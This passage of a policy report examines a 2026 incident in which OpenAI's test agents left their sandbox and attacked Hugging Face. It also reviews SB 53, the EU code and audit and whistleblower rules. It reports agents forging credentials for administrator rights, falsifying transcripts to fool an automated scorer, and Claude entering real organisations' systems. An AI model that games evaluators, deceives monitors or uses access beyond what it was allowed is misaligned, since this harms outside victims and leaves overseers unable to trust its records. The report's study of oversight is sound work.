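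The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company's logs had been enough to show everything that happened, which supports the advice from Zhao and from Dai and colleagues to check a log against a second source.

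Outsiders needed OpenAI's permission to go further. The three METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. This was a good check, although OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

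OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. Through its access, METR found instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible. They wanted to fool the scorer, which they thought would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

That mistaken belief also led agents to falsify some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different action from the one they took. METR found only small, obvious trials of this, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR read.

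The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Future investigators will probably face the same problem, since an incident with hundreds of agents produces more text than people can check.

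OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. Outsiders can now reconstruct much of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but they have only OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

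### Whether SB 53 required a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told state legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's John Lindsay declined to give a definite legal classification there, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says it is "far from clear" whether the event met the threshold.

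The law applies only if at least one of the models was a frontier model, and Arnold and Llerena assume that both were. The table sets out the arguments under each of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

| Definition | For a report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or removes a model's weights without authority, causing death or injury | no serious argument | nobody was hurt, and the published accounts describe no theft of weights |
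| A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm | the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as sources of catastrophic risk | the law also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the actual harm was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | the agents left their sandbox, and OpenAI took days to discover the attack | nobody was hurt |
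| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | agents falsified records and used forged credentials inside OpenAI's systems | the falsified records were meant for a scorer, and the higher risk is disputed |

The argument from catastrophic risk works only if "harm" includes smaller losses. That reading is strained, because the law treats the scale of the possible damage as part of the risk.

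The requirement of death or injury is less open to dispute. The same statute's whistleblower protections define a critical safety incident to include theft of model weights that leads to property damage. The legislators left property damage out of the matching definition for incident reports, probably on purpose.

OpenAI plausibly owed a report only under the deception definition, and every part of that definition has to apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's findings in August strengthened the case for deception. But METR also found that whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they were targeting the automated scorer, not a person. A scorer that measures ability is arguably not a safety control. However, the agents also used forged credentials to get administrator rights,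 and it is harder to argue that access restrictions are not controls.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on an uninvolved company. The exception would apply only if a court took "this behavior" to include any attempt to get around security.

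The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the damage was limited and that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase what it could do in an attack. A supporter of reporting could answer that the agents had done more than show ability, because they had attacked a real company without instructions. OpenAI also described the result as a "critical shift in the security landscape". Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but not certain, and he gave it 16 days before the evidence of falsified records became public.

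A mandatory report would have added little in any case, because OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than the four short items SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the sandbox had been, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. The August reports answered some of these questions, but SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to answer them.

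A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but less so for an attack by the company's own models, which is close to the danger the law describes.

### The same facts under the EU code

The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is killed or injured. But the code covers general-purpose models as the AI Act defines them, and that definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's research model seems to fit that exception. Under the code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's development, but it would be difficult to turn that into a duty to report on a prototype that never reached the market.

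The case for applying the code is stronger for Sol, which was on the market. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face production server while others took data from private datasets. Sol's smaller role could be enough, because the code covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly. OpenAI could reply that customers never received this version of Sol, which had reduced safeguards, and that the research model would probably have succeeded without it.

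OpenAI had good reason to suspect its models on 20 July, so if the duty applied, a report was due by 25 July. Announcing the incident publicly on 21 July would not have satisfied a duty to notify the AI Office. The title of Hennis's article indicates that OpenAI filed a serious incident report, though commentators disagree about whether it had to.

An earlier report might have been more useful. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of its shared service. If that had counted as a serious breach, the report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The legal argument for counting it is weaker, because the breach was inside OpenAI and the research model had carried out at least part of it. Still, an official who read the report could have asked why the tests had already resumed.

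### Other incidents and the response

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its model Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, while Claude had been instructed that it had no connection. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the tests' invented targets. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that Claude had not escaped from a sandbox. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 could not have covered its actions even if they had caused serious injuries.

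Anthropic already had the evidence in its logs, but looked for it only after a competitor disclosed an incident. This is a strong practical argument for companies to share reports with each other. Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

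Nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents, because the only known ones are those that companies looked for and published or that reporters found. The Hugging Face case does prove that a major break-in can involve a model with no card and fall outside the clear terms of a reporting law. A wider law might not have prevented the attack, however. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks beforehand and let the test continue, and officials might have made the same judgment.

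On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

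This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, remove the dispute over deception and drop the requirement that somebody be hurt. But it would probably not cover the events of 26 June to 5 July, because the agents broke into OpenAI's own service and not a third party's. A duty limited to outside victims would miss that kind of warning. OpenAI separately proposed stronger security throughout a model's development, which might reduce such incidents without requiring anyone to report them to the state.

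Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the proposal, since many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit was more suspicious, suggesting that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint. The request also came in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

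California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. In its August report, OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the state could use the report's chronology, which includes the notes in May, the alert on 27 June and the outage on 4 July, to argue that OpenAI should have expected more trouble. OpenAI published that chronology voluntarily, so other companies' lawyers may now advise them to publish less.

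## Who checks the records and what happens when they are false

A developer writes its own model cards and incident reports, and its own software writes the logs. Any of these records may be wrong because someone made a mistake, left out an awkward fact or lied. Outsiders can check them in several ways, but most of these require the developer's cooperation at some point.

### Comparing one record with another

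The easiest way to check records is to compare those that ought to agree. Suppose an AI developer, Harrow, reports in its model card that its agent tried to get round a restriction in 1 of every 10,000 test tasks. Customers then give the agent 2 million tasks in its first month. At that rate the logs should contain about 200 attempts, but they contain 1,400. On 1 March one attempt succeeds and someone gets hurt. Harrow describes this in its incident report as the first of its kind, although the logs contain many other attempts.

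| Records | Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and log | about 200 attempts expected, 1,400 logged | customers set harder tasks than Harrow's testers did | the results of the same tests on a random sample of customers' tasks |
| Incident report and log | "first" attempt on 1 March, but a similar entry on 9 February | the February entry raised no alert, so nobody read it | alerts and staff messages from February |
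| Incident report and card | the agent used a web browser, which the card doesn't mention | Harrow added the browser after release | the product's change history |

A mismatch between the records is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied. Matching records don't prove that Harrow is right either, because all three can miss the same thing. If Harrow's monitoring software can't recognise a certain trick, nobody will report it, and the next model card will give a misleadingly low rate. A record from outside the company might expose the problem, as Hugging Face's server records helped to do in July.

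Few people can make these comparisons. The public can read the model card but not the logs or the incident report, and Cal OES receives the incident report but not the logs.

### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Office can go furthest in checking records. Under the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, developers have also risked fines, including for refusing to supply information or for supplying information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

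The July amendment added periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Suppose that in 2028 Harrow, with annual revenue of $2 billion, sells a hiring tool of its own and refuses to hand over the logs. Its average daily turnover is about $5.5 million, so each day of refusal could cost it up to $274,000. A company might accept a single fine to keep a secret, but with daily payments the total keeps growing until the company complies.

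The AI Office still has to know what to ask for, because a company can answer a narrow question accurately and leave out what matters. Similarly, OpenAI's July statement was about models planned for release and left out the later activity inside its own systems.

SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to demand logs or test models. The office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

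### Employees who speak up

An employee may know that a record is false when outsiders have no reason to suspect it. California's labour law already protected employees who reported legal violations, and SB 53 created new violations for them to report, such as a misleading safety statement or a missing incident report. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the company's response to their report, and inform the board every quarter.

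The Institute for Law & AI finds several gaps in this protection. The protection doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, whom AI companies often hire to look for weaknesses in their models. The risk must also reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and its size is hard to estimate in advance. An engineer who feared that a model might kill 20 people, rather than more than 50, would have no special protection unless the company had broken a law.

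If a company retaliates against an employee, the state can fine it up to $10,000, an amount Harrow earns in less than three minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent. Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue for retaliation and recover their legal fees, and SB 53 shifts part of the burden of proof to the company.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some ways, since it protects contractors and covers reports of serious danger to even one person. Illinois and Connecticut have largely copied California's approach. Even a well-protected employee can report only what she knows, and the authority that receives her report still needs the power and expertise to follow it up.

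### What a false record costs

Under each of the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The amounts for New York and Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The last column shows how long Harrow takes to earn enough to cover the maximum penalty.

| | Maximum penalty | Harrow's revenue over |
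|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 4.4 hours |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 4.4 hours |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 13 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

The EU's maximum for Harrow is $60 million, so California would have to prove 60 separate violations to match it. The state penalties also matter less as a developer grows. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If finishing a promised safety test would delay a model that brings in $5 million a week, breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it, even if the company were certain to pay the maximum for one violation.

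Smaller frontier developers may face no civil penalty. New York's penalty clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, applies only when a "large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. SB 53 has a similar limit. Smaller developers must still publish model cards and report incidents, but the attorney general can't use these clauses to penalize them if they don't.

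A false record could lead to penalties, and it could also become evidence in a lawsuit like the one California filed against OpenAI in November over the July attack.

### The first allegation under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

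OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

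The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make its case because both documents were public, so the law worked in that respect. But outsiders could only compare the wording of the documents, which didn't establish whether the model really lacked the ability in question. OpenAI had also explained its rule in the safety report for the model that the rule was supposed to restrict, and a framework means little if a company can decide how to interpret it at the moment of release. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could easily have clarified the wording beforehand.

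If the case reached court, good faith might be only a partial defense for OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

Even an accurate and complete record may not achieve what legislators hoped. Shen, Liu and colleagues studied laws on disclosing training data and found three gaps (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).

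The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. Suppose Maria wants to know whether Harrow, an AI developer, trained its model on her old blog. California's training-data law requires developers to disclose whether their datasets contain personal information, but a "yes" wouldn't tell her whether her own posts were included. She would need a way to submit a passage and find out whether it was in the data, and no current law requires developers to provide one.

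The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what companies are required to do and what they actually do. Shen and colleagues see a warning in nutrition labels, which campaigners often compare with AI disclosures. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later gave up this random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law. Competitors can, but when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims, a jury sided with Coca-Cola. Regulators also investigated POM's own health claims.

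California's training-data law names no agency to enforce it, and the penalty is probably at most $2,500 per violation under the state's general unfair competition law. Disclosing the use of copyrighted books may invite a much more expensive lawsuit, so a developer that used them could rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

The "impact gap" is the difference between what people disclose and what changes as a result. When US food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. AI developers could similarly list thousands of data sources without making readers better informed. Customers may also have no alternative if every developer trains on most of the internet.

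The enforcement gap should be easier to close for frontier models than for food. Food regulators face hundreds of thousands of label claims, while the state frontier laws cover only a handful of developers, so officials could examine all of their model cards. SB 53 also names an enforcer. But it still has the specification gap, since a developer can report a death without explaining its cause.

Shen and colleagues recommend giving journalists, researchers and nonprofits the means to interpret disclosures for everyone else. The Midas Project played this role with OpenAI's framework, but the state had to decide whether there would be any consequences.

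### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more hopeful view. In the approach it describes, the state trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. The main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws.

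Legislators can act on a disclosure even if no customer changes products, which is a good answer to the impact gap. For example, California legislators introduced a bill in December that responds directly to OpenAI's account of the July attack.

The approach is less convincing on enforcement because SB 53, without audits or inspections, relies heavily on trust. Ziosi et al. accept that California should pass further laws. They want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and to get enough information about serious incidents.

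### Independent tests and audits

A tester examines the model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. An auditor could confirm that Harrow ran every test in its framework but not notice that the tests were too easy. If a tester found a dangerous ability, they might not learn that Harrow's managers had ignored a warning about it.

Testers usually depend on the developer for access, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic proposed stronger terms in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would see the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, then publish a review that covered whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers still would not see the redacted material, but the evaluators could warn them if the public version was misleading.

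Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. Auditors must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer may also redact the auditor's report before publishing it or sending it to the state, so officials may not see the passages that concern them most.

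California took a softer approach in September, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how it will designate expert verifiers. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verifier, and verifiers propose their own tests and methods. A June draft would have created a seven-member commission to write common standards. Without such standards, two verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a developer could choose the more lenient verifier.

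According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the software industry's trade association opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian regime, while OpenAI supported them. OpenAI is also one of the six companies due to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord. That commitment is voluntary, so the Accord itself sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor's findings.

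The ASSURE Act, the bill that California legislators introduced on 7 December as AB 1, would go much further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives the main points:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.
- Developers would assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model in-house as well as before releasing it.
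- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger, and the definition would cover events like the July attack.
- Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

The bill would also define large developers by their spending instead of their revenue, with a threshold of more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This would cover a startup that has billions from investors but few sales.

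If the state assigned evaluators to work inside AI developers, the developers could not choose their own inspectors, and the evaluators could notice problems that a yearly visit would miss. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, a risk the state could reduce by rotating evaluators. The developer would also still run the systems that produce the logs.

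### Who audits the auditors, and who pays

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises California's second new law, AB 1405, which provides some oversight of auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must be on a state register. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, but its law does not create a register.

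A second auditor can check the first one's work only if the evidence still exists. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from taking notes, copying documents or removing documents from the building. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence to support the verdict if someone later questioned it. The developer could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor examined.

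In Illinois the developer pays the auditor, and California's SB 813 lets verifiers take money from the companies they assess. Neither state allows the fee to depend on the result, but an auditor may still want the company to hire it again. If Harrow pays an auditor $3 million a year, the auditor keeps this year's fee whatever it finds but could lose the next ten years' fees by writing a harsh report.

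New York charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. California could combine this with the ASSURE Act's approach by assigning the evaluators itself and billing all the large developers together, so that no evaluator's income would depend on one company's goodwill.

Future jobs could also compromise an auditor's independence. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. People in this small field also move between institutions. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another Cal OES, and an adviser OpenAI. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had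 audited. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.
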